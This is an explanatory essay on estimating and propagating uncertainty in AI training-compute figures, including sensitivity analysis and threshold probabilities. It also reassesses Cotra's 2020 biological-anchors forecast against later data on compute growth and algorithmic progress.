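The ratio of training tokens to parameters is ambiguous for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2's ratio is 24 times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter if only active parameters are counted, and slightly below it if all parameters are counted. Hoffmann's experiments don't show which count is right, because they used models in which every parameter processes every token. An outsider who assumed 20 tokens per active parameter for Kimi K2 would have underestimated its training compute by a factor of 24. Because of this ambiguity, Nesov could halve the assumed ratio for Claude Opus without contradicting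 any scaling law.

Kimi K2.5 has a high ratio of training tokens to parameters because Moonshot AI made it by training the finished Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. This doubled the tokens per parameter without changing the model's size, so the final ratio reflects two rounds of training rather than a single choice about the best way to split compute between model size and data.

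A shortage of text has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, about 55 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Developers can repeat text, but with diminishing returns. According to DeepTech深科技, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that the value of a token falls by a fixed proportion with each repeat, and Lovelace and colleagues found in 2026 that repetition harms larger models more. The power law assumes that every token is new, so for the very large models that forecasters care about, it may give more samples than any developer could supply from text alone.

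## Measuring how much each assumption moves the estimate

The data exponent is only one of several uncertain numbers in a compute estimate, and an estimator with limited time needs to know which of them matter most. Sensitivity analysis is a way to find out. It takes five steps:

1. List every input, including those that seem settled.
2. Give each one a distribution on a logarithmic scale, where double the central value and half of it are equally far away.
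3. Change one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values, and note how far the result moves.
4. Draw random values for all the inputs at once, calculate the total, and repeat thousands of times.
5. Divide the variance of the results among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation.

The estimator can find an input's share of the variance in a simulation by fixing that input at one value, rerunning the simulation and measuring how much the variance falls. The input's share is the average fall over many of its values. For a simple product of independent inputs, a short formula gives the same answer.

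### From a range to a distribution

Most people find it easier to state a range than a standard deviation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratio of the total compute used to develop a model to the compute of its final training run. Smaller versions of GPT-3 had added 14 per cent to the compute of the main run, and the developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Based on evidence like this, the paper uses a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90 per cent interval of 1.2 to 4.

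A lognormal distribution with a 90 per cent interval from 1.2 to 4 has its median at the square root of 1.2 × 4, or 2.2. On a log scale, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the median, so the standard deviation is log₁₀(4/1.2) divided by 3.29. This equals 0.16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.4.

The range for an assumption should usually be wider than the spread of the data when there are few data points. Cottier and colleagues knew the ratio of server price to chip price for only three chips, and it ran from 1.54 to 1.69. They used an interval of 1.3 to 2.1.

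The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database can also be converted to standard deviations. The 90 per cent intervals for "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" extend by factors of 3, 10 and 31 in each direction, so the standard deviations are factors of about 2, 4 and 8. An estimate still counts as Confident if only the utilisation rate is unknown. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate Speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates.

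### Why the variances add

For a language model whose training included RL, the usual formula needs one more factor:

**compute = 6 × N × D × M**

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and M is the ratio of total compute to pretraining compute. If RL took half as much compute as pretraining, M is 1.5. Taking logarithms gives:

**log(compute) = log 6 + log N + log D + log M**

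The 6 is a constant here, so it adds no spread. Let x be the distance of log N from its mean, and y the distance of log D from its mean. The squared distance of their sum is x² + 2xy + y². Averaged over all the possibilities, x² is the variance of log N and y² is the variance of log D. If the two inputs are independent, knowing that x is high says nothing about y, so xy averages to zero. The same argument covers the third input:

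**σ² = σ_N² + σ_D² + σ_M²**

Each σ is a standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Because each σ is squared, an input with twice the standard deviation of another contributes four times as much to the variance.

### A secret training run

In this hypothetical example, a model's developer has published nothing, and the estimator's central guesses are 200 billion active parameters, 28 trillion tokens and an M of 1.5, which give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter and token counts are each uncertain by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation), and M by a factor of 1.3.

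| Input | Range, one standard deviation each way | Compute if only this input changes | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100–400 billion | 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 47% |
| Tokens | 14–56 trillion | 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 47% |
| M | 1.15–1.95 | 3.8 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 | 7% |

A factor of 2 is 0.301 orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1.3 is 0.114. The total variance is 0.301² + 0.301² + 0.114² = 0.194, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.8. The 90 per cent interval extends by a factor of 5.3 in each direction, from 9.4 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

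The central figure is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below. The mean is higher, at 8.4 × 10^25, because the high possible values are much further from the median, in absolute terms, than the low ones. The means are the right figures to add when estimating the total compute of many models.

The formula has a small flaw in this example because a log-normal M has a 6 per cent chance of being below 1, which would mean that RL used negative compute. The estimator could avoid this by giving RL compute its own distribution and adding it to pretraining compute. The total would then no longer be a pure product, so the estimator would need a simulation to find its spread.

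### The chance of crossing a threshold

A regulator may care less about the best guess than about whether the model is above 10^26 FLOP. For a log-normal estimate, the chance is:

**chance = 1 − Φ(log(threshold / median) / σ)**

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. Here the threshold is twice the median, or 0.30 orders of magnitude above it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.44 gives a z of 0.68, and about 25 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point. In a simulation, the estimator would count how many totals were above 10^26.

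A model whose estimated compute is half the threshold has a one in four chance of being over it, and a 94 per cent chance of exceeding the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The chance that training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP depends on the estimate's spread as well as its median. With a median of 5 × 10^25, the chance would be 15 per cent for an estimate that deserved Epoch AI's Confident label, 31 per cent for a Likely one and 37 per cent for a Speculative one. A wider spread can't raise it above 50 per cent, because half the probability always lies below the median.

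### When size and data are linked

These figures assume that the parameter and token counts come from separate evidence. If the two guesses are linked, the term 2xy no longer averages to zero, and the variance of the total becomes:

**σ² = σ_N² + σ_D² + 2ρσ_Nσ_D + σ_M²**

The correlation ρ is 1 if the two errors always move together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to offset each other. The table keeps every individual uncertainty the same and changes only ρ.

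| ρ | When it might apply | Typical error | 90% interval, each way | Chance above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Data-centre evidence limits the total, so a larger model implies less data | 2.1× | 3.4× | 17% |
| 0 | Separate evidence for each | 2.8× | 5.3× | 25% |
| 0.5 | Token count partly derived from model size | 3.4× | 7.5× | 29% |
| 1 | Tokens are a fixed multiple of parameters | 4.1× | 10× | 31% |

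Full correlation almost doubles the interval in each direction but raises the chance of exceeding 10^26 by only six percentage points. It lowers the chance of exceeding 10^25 by a similar amount, from 94 to 87 per cent.

The interval in the last row is still too narrow for an estimator who borrowed the ratio of tokens to parameters from another model, because it was calculated as if that ratio were known. If the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2, the 90 per cent interval widens to a factor of 13 in each direction. The safest way to simulate this is to draw the parameter count, then the ratio, and multiply the two to get the number of tokens.

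### A forecast for a new task

The same arithmetic works for Cotra's formula, but the errors are much larger. Suppose a forecaster's central values are 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (F), a horizon of 10^5 seconds (H) and 10^14 samples, which multiply to 10^35 FLOP. Suppose also that the standard deviations are one order of magnitude for F, two for H and one for the number of samples.

The variances are 1, 4 and 1, so the horizon accounts for two thirds of the total of 6. The standard deviation is 2.4 orders of magnitude, and the 90 per cent interval runs from about 10^31 to 10^39 FLOP. Fixing the horizon at 10^5 seconds would narrow the interval to about 5 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^37 FLOP, with no new evidence to justify the added precision.

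In Cotra's method, however, an error of one order of magnitude in F causes an error of 0.8 orders in the number of samples. If F and the number of samples each have a standard deviation of one order, the part of the samples' standard deviation that doesn't come from F is 0.6 orders (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

| Source of uncertainty | Share if treated as independent | Share with the link included |
|---|---|---|
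| Horizon | 67% | 53% |
| F, including its effect on samples | 17% | 43% |
| Samples, for other reasons | 17% | 5% |

The total variance rises from 6 to 7.6. The horizon still matters most, but uncertainty about the brain's computation now matters nearly as much. Ignoring the link would badly understate how much uncertainty about the brain's computation matters.

### The spread in published estimates

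Cottier and colleagues ran this kind of simulation for the cost of training, which, like a compute estimate, depends on chip-hours. They used normal distributions for the utilisation rate and the rate at which hardware loses value, and log-normal distributions for every other input. They then rescaled the results to a median of 1.

| Quantity | 90% interval, relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware, Nvidia-type chips (GPUs) | 0.5–2× |
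| Buying the hardware, Google's TPUs | 0.2–4× |
| Hardware and energy used in the final run, GPUs | 0.3–4× |
| Hardware and energy used in the final run, TPUs | 0.2–5× |

The TPU estimates are wider because Google doesn't sell these chips, so there is no price to look up. For GPUs, the most influential inputs were the chip price, accurate within a factor of 2, and the chip-hours, accurate within a factor of 3. Adding their variances on a log scale gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of 3.7, with chip-hours contributing about 70 per cent of the variance. The simulated result is close to this, so the other inputs evidently made little difference.

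Few developers have published enough information to check these intervals. OPT-175B's logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, 2.8 times the $700,000 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for hardware and energy. For BLOOM, another open model, the grant and energy figures imply about $1.2 million, compared with an estimate of $800,000. Both implied costs fall inside the interval, but both are higher than estimated, and two cases are too few to tell whether this reflects bias or chance.

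### Variance shares depend on the errors assumed

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated how much each input contributed to the uncertainty in the carbon emitted by training 5,227 open models. They multiplied each model's training FLOP by the electricity used per FLOP and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. They then assumed errors of 30, 20 and 10 per cent in these inputs, respectively, and drew 1,000 random values for each. The FLOP estimate accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, electricity per FLOP for 27 per cent and carbon per unit of electricity for 7 per cent.

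Those shares follow almost entirely from the assumed errors. The squares of 30, 20 and 10 are in the ratio 9:4:1, which gives shares of 64, 29 and 7 per cent without a simulation. The paper's general rule is that the relative error of a product is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors. When the errors are small, this is approximately the same as adding log variances.

It therefore matters whether 30 per cent is the right error for the FLOP. Wang, Ming and colleagues also list typical errors for different levels of disclosure, which give very different shares. The table uses the middle of each of their ranges.

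| What is known about the model | Error in FLOP | FLOP share | Hardware share | Grid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to calculate the FLOP | 10% | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Only the number of parameters | 70% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

For a well-documented model, better hardware data would help most. For a poorly documented one, almost nothing matters except the training compute.

The researchers also tested their method by hiding data about well-documented models and estimating the emissions again. When they kept the FLOP but hid the hardware details and running time, half of the estimates were within 57 per cent of the original figure and nine in ten were within 120 per cent. When they kept only parameter counts, these margins rose to 99 and 192 per cent. The test was probably lenient, because they had calibrated the method on the same group of models.

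An error of 120 per cent means an estimate up to 2.2 times the true value, although the paper's main text describes it as a difference of about 1.2 times. Another reason to work with factors and logarithms is that an estimate can't be more than 100 per cent too low, but it can be 120 per cent too high.

### Changing one input at a time

One-at-a-time tests are easy to run and explain. Cottier and colleagues used them to check their finding that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. Using the ends of the 90 per cent interval for hardware depreciation changed the estimated costs by −15 and +10 per cent on average, and different assumptions about when training started changed them by −4 and +10 per cent. Neither test changed the growth rate much. An error that raises every estimate by the same percentage doesn't affect the growth rate, so the growth rate can be reliable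 even when the individual estimates are uncertain.

How much an assumption moves the estimate can depend on the date or threshold. Epoch AI varied each of the six inputs to its projection of how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. In the early years of the projection, the count depended heavily on how many notable models use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. That input hardly mattered by 2030, because the largest runs will probably be far above 10^26 FLOP by then and most models over the threshold will not be near the frontier.

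The total number of models and the distribution of compute among them mattered more consistently. Using the distribution from a different year could change the count by up to a factor of two. Chip efficiency and the length of training runs had little effect because their plausible values varied by a factor of only 3 to 10. Investment in the largest cluster ranged from $30 billion to $1 trillion in 2030, a factor of about 33 (the article's text gives 300).

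Changing one input at a time can't show how inputs affect each other. Epoch AI notes, for instance, that higher investment might lead to better chips, and that faster improvement in chips might encourage shorter training runs, but its projection leaves out these effects.

### What an interval can leave out

A published interval reflects only the uncertainties included in its calculation. Epoch AI's charts show 80 per cent intervals around each projection, but these include only uncertainty in chip efficiency, run length and the spread of compute among models. Investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier are fixed within each scenario. Readers can see the effect of these three inputs only by comparing the scenarios, which give 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The lowest scenario sets all three inputs low and the highest sets them all high, so the full range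 assumes that errors in the three inputs all go in the same direction.

An analyst can reasonably fix an input after showing that the input hardly affects the estimate, as with the grid's share for a poorly documented model. Fixing an input only because its value is hard to guess is a mistake, and reviewers have criticized Cotra's forecast for this.

Shared bias is harder to detect because it shifts the central estimate without changing the width of the range. For example, IT之家 reported Anthropic's complaint that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute. If the central estimate for the secret run were double what it should be, the correct chance of crossing 10^26 would be 9 per cent instead of 25. Taking more random draws would not expose the error, nor would averaging ten estimates that all used the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Only outside evidence, such as a disclosure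 or a test on models whose compute is known, can expose it.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Suppose an estimator can't tell whether a developer trained a new model from scratch, with a median of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or continued training an older one, with a median of 10^26 FLOP once the earlier training is included. If the two are equally likely, the total variance is the average variance within the two accounts plus the variance between their medians. Each median is 0.30 orders of magnitude from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.30², or 0.09. Adding this to the earlier 0.194 raises the typical error from a factor of 2.8 to 3.4. An interval based on either account alone would omit the variance between them.

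Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the intervals in their forecast of model counts do not account for a known selection bias. Epoch AI tested its method on past data and found that two-year projections were off by five models on average and five-year projections by 8.5. The test supports the basic method, but it extrapolated the compute of the largest runs directly instead of deriving it from investment, so it did not test that derivation.

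### Ranking research by what it could remove

Epoch AI used its sensitivity analysis partly to find inputs that needed more careful study. The table shows how much various findings would improve the forecast above, assuming its inputs are independent.

| What researchers learn | Variance left | 90% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6 | 11,000× |
| F exactly, or the number of samples exactly | 5 | 4,800× |
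| H to within a factor of 10 instead of 100 | 3 | 700× |
| H exactly | 2 | 210× |

Halving the horizon's standard deviation removes three times as much variance as learning F exactly, but horizons are expensive to measure and the attempt may fail. Suppose a $10 million programme had an even chance of halving the horizon's standard deviation. It would remove 1.5 units of variance on average, or 0.15 per million dollars. A $1 million study that was certain to settle F would remove 1 unit per million dollars, so it should come first, even though the horizon contributes more uncertainty. If we include the link between F and the samples, settling F removes 3.24 units, which strengthens the case for doing that study first.

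For the secret training run, learning the token count would narrow the 90 per cent interval from a factor of 5.3 either side of the central estimate to a factor of 3.4. Learning how much compute went to RL would narrow it only to a factor of 5.0. The token count could also change what a regulator does. The chance that the model is above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 25 to 50 per cent if the token count were 56 trillion, and drop to 3 per cent if it were 14 trillion. For a model with a central estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the same spread, the chance is only about 0.2 per cent, so learning its token count would be unlikely to change any decision about that threshold, even though it would remove just as much variance.

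## How the 2020 forecast of training requirements fared

Researchers can now use six years of data to check some of the inputs to Cotra's 2020 forecast and see which deserved the most work. Cotra gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2052. Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that by February 2026 most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. No transformative system exists yet, so nobody can score the date itself.

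### From a compute requirement to a date

Forecasters work in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If a training run uses 10^26 FLOP, and methods have become 100 times as efficient since 2020, the run has an effective compute of 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. At a steady growth rate, the wait is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year:

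**years = log(compute required / compute used now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The median of Cotra's combined distribution was near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, would close the gap in about 21 years, by 2041.

Cotra's date was later because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it levelled off near 1 per cent of GDP. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, the rates after 2025 give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace 11.5 orders of magnitude take 29 years.

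### Davidson's model and Crox's review

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's model. His summary treats every improvement in method as a multiplier on physical compute, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up the rest. In its central run, automating the whole economy required 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods and happened around 2040.

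*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), by John Crox, then replaced Davidson's inputs with newer figures, mostly from Epoch AI. Alexander used the review to compare what Cotra and Davidson had expected with what happened. The figure below for expected growth in physical compute comes from dividing the other two figures in its column.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
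|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithmic progress was 2.3 times faster than expected, and physical compute grew 1.3 times faster than expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

Crox gives a wider gap for Davidson's interactive model, with growth of about 2.5-fold in the model and 12-fold in reality. Removing the same rates of algorithmic progress leaves physical compute growing 1.9-fold in the model and fourfold in reality. On these figures, algorithmic progress is still the largest source of error, by a small margin.

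Crox also lowered the compute requirement, and his results show how much each change contributed.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The growth figures alone bring the model's date only to 2034, not to 2030, the date Alexander attributes to Epoch AI's numbers. The other four years come from the lower training requirement, which is much closer to a guess. To estimate it, Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, put their effective compute at around 10^27 FLOP, and applied Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. He called this the more debatable of his two changes and allowed that the true share could be 0.25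 or 15 per cent.

The lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years at the old growth rate but only six at the new one, because each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster.

### Why one study of image classifiers misled

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and counted the FLOP each one needed. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

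That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the compute required halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative task that nobody has yet trained a model to do. Such a task might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and movement. These arguments were reasonable, but her adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the difference between the study's rate and the threefold annual rate that Epoch AI later measured for language models.

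The study held performance at the 2012 level, which soon became easy to reach. Alexander cites later research in which measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and the hard tasks that frontier developers work on.

A fixed target also means that each new network uses less compute than the last, so the study could not detect improvements that help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. That figure is shaky because the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, but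 the transformer's advantage did grow with compute in the experiments.

The image classifiers were also all trained on the same standard set of pictures. According to Epoch AI, better training data may account for most of the recent progress in language models, and a study that keeps the data fixed cannot measure that effect.

### How fast methods are improving now

There is still no agreed rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a published range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The usual reference, a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors, found that the compute needed in pretraining fell by a factor of 3 a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same central figure in 2025.

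*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale so that a 2023 model can be compared with a 2025 model even if they were given different tests. Its main method gives a sixfold improvement a year. A more direct method, based on later models that reach the same score with less compute, gives about tenfold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

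MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with an inefficient model is easy, so this rate is probably too high for a forecast of the frontier. Epoch AI lists the author's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

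The last column below assumes that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Years to gain five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's assumption | 1.3× | none | 7.5 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× | 4.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× | 3.7 |
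| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 3.2 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16–60× | 2–200× | 2.8–2.1 |

The ranges are wide because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years. Small samples can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, on the figures in that comparison, used a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million.

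Even a tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by the changes engineers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of that size would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, though the two designs have a lot in common. Better data and scale may explain part of the estimated gain, and compute that the estimates leave out may explain another part. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if the estimate leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

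The rate may also be changing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was given access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its interval was 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. Its co-founder McCandlish conceded that this makes the work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

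### Did the horizon matter?

Cotra spent far more effort on the compute requirement than on growth, and effective horizon length was her largest uncertainty. Alexander argues that horizon length hardly affected the result. The forecast had to cover a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, so in his view the differences between horizons matter little compared with an error in a growth rate, which compounds every year.

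Dividing Cotra's medians by the two growth rates gives a way to test this.

| Horizon | Requirement, FLOP | Years from 2020 at 3.6× | Years from 2020 at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 | 14 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 | 21 | 11 |
| Long | 10^38 | 27 | 15 |

For the medium horizon, correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by nine or ten years. Moving from a short horizon to a long one delays the date by about 13 years at the old growth rate and seven at the new one. In 2020, the horizon therefore mattered about as much as the growth rate. It still matters, though each order of magnitude now adds fewer years. Raising the horizon from one second to 28 hours adds five orders of magnitude, which take nine years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and five at 10.7-fold.

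Alexander is right that a forecaster who kept only the medium horizon would get almost the same median date as Cotra, because her extreme anchors roughly balance. But that balance depends on her weights, and it doesn't help anyone decide which horizon is correct. The choice can change the forecast considerably. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander put his slower assumptions about spending and prices into Cotra's spreadsheet. The long-horizon anchor then gave only a 40 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, while four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070.

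Alexander also confuses the time a task takes a person, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the wait for feedback in training. He notes that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving through tasks that take hours, and concludes that this rules out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. He also doubts that horizons of years are necessary, since the average employee of an AI lab may stay less than a year and still do valuable work. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do an hour's programming, which is, if anything, evidence that training with short feedback loops can achieve more than Cotra expected. The point about employees has some bearing on training, because if people can hand over work in pieces, a developer may also be able to grade it in pieces.

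### What the critics got right

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, complained that Cotra had entered the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values rather than as distributions that change over time. This made the forecast overconfident. With two more years of data, he also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. His complaint about fixed values is well founded. Her 11.5 orders of magnitude would take 29 years if growth were 2.5-fold a year, but 11.5 years if it were 10-fold. With fixed values, she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now think most likely.

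In a reply to a reader of the draft, Cotra agreed that the model should include wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress. She named this as one of the most important directions for research, along with a better understanding of effective horizon length and a narrower range for model size. She also wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

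The blogger nostalgebraist objected to that division of effort. He thought the model looked elaborate but depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the continued fall in the price of compute described by Moore's law. He mentioned the single study of image classifiers almost in passing. Of these two inputs, only the price trend turned out to be fairly accurate, but the arithmetic supports his general point. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a threefold error in that growth factor moves the forecast date as far as a nearly 200,000-fold error in the compute requirement.

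Alexander's 2022 experiment did not show this because he changed many inputs at once. He sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months, but also slowed the fall in prices, reduced the maximum spending to 0.1 per cent of GDP and altered the weights. Some of these changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the median moved only from 2052 to 2065, and he concluded that the changes did little.

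Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what an artificial system will need, and that if the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new one long before then. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make about how transformative AI would be developed.

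The argument restarted in 2026. Alexander says in Cotra's favour that progress has stayed smooth and measurable, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, and points to models that improve by computing for longer before they answer. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, instead of the usual hundred, so some of the improvement that used to come from scale evidently came from a change of method. A commenter answered that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

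The same post argues that absurd anchors do not cancel out. If an economist's low forecast for next year assumed the Second Coming and the high one assumed help from aliens, a sensible-looking middle would not reassure a prime minister. The analogy applies to Cotra's evolution anchor, which treats almost every ancestor as a worm. It applies less to the medium-horizon anchor, because she derived that from brain estimates and scaling laws, and it would give much the same central date without the evolution anchor.

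The post also says that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. Yudkowsky did expect AI sooner, and if it arrives by the early 2030s, his date will have been much better than hers, but that would not show that his reasons were correct. As Alexander points out, Yudkowsky expected either that deep learning would succeed quickly or that something would replace it, and so far the evidence favours deep learning, which Cotra's model assumed.

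### The requirement that nobody has observed

So far, the data have corrected only the forecast's assumptions about growth. The other half of the calculation, the compute a transformative system would need, is as uncertain as it was in 2020, and Crox's lower figure for it is based on a judgement about what 2024 models could do. A forecast that underestimated both growth and the compute required could still give the right year, because the two errors would offset each other.

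To check Cotra's lower estimates against a new model, a forecaster has to convert the model's training compute into 2020 terms. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and did not transform the economy. Whether it rules out any of those estimates depends on how much the forecaster adjusts for five years of algorithmic progress.

| Efficiency gain per year | Grok 4's effective compute in 2020 terms | Compared with the short-horizon median of 10^31 |
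|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 600 times lower |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 80 times lower |
| 10× | 5 × 10^31 FLOP | 5 times higher |
| 50× | 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP | 16,000 times higher |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, Grok 4 provides no evidence about whether short horizons are enough, because no model has come near the required compute. If it improves tenfold a year, Grok 4 has already passed Cotra's short-horizon median, which is some evidence that short horizons are not enough. At 50-fold, Grok 4 has passed the medium-horizon median as well. All these rates come mostly from benchmark scores, and a method that cuts the compute needed to train a model for a mathematics test by a factor of 100 may save much less on a task whose results take months to arrive.
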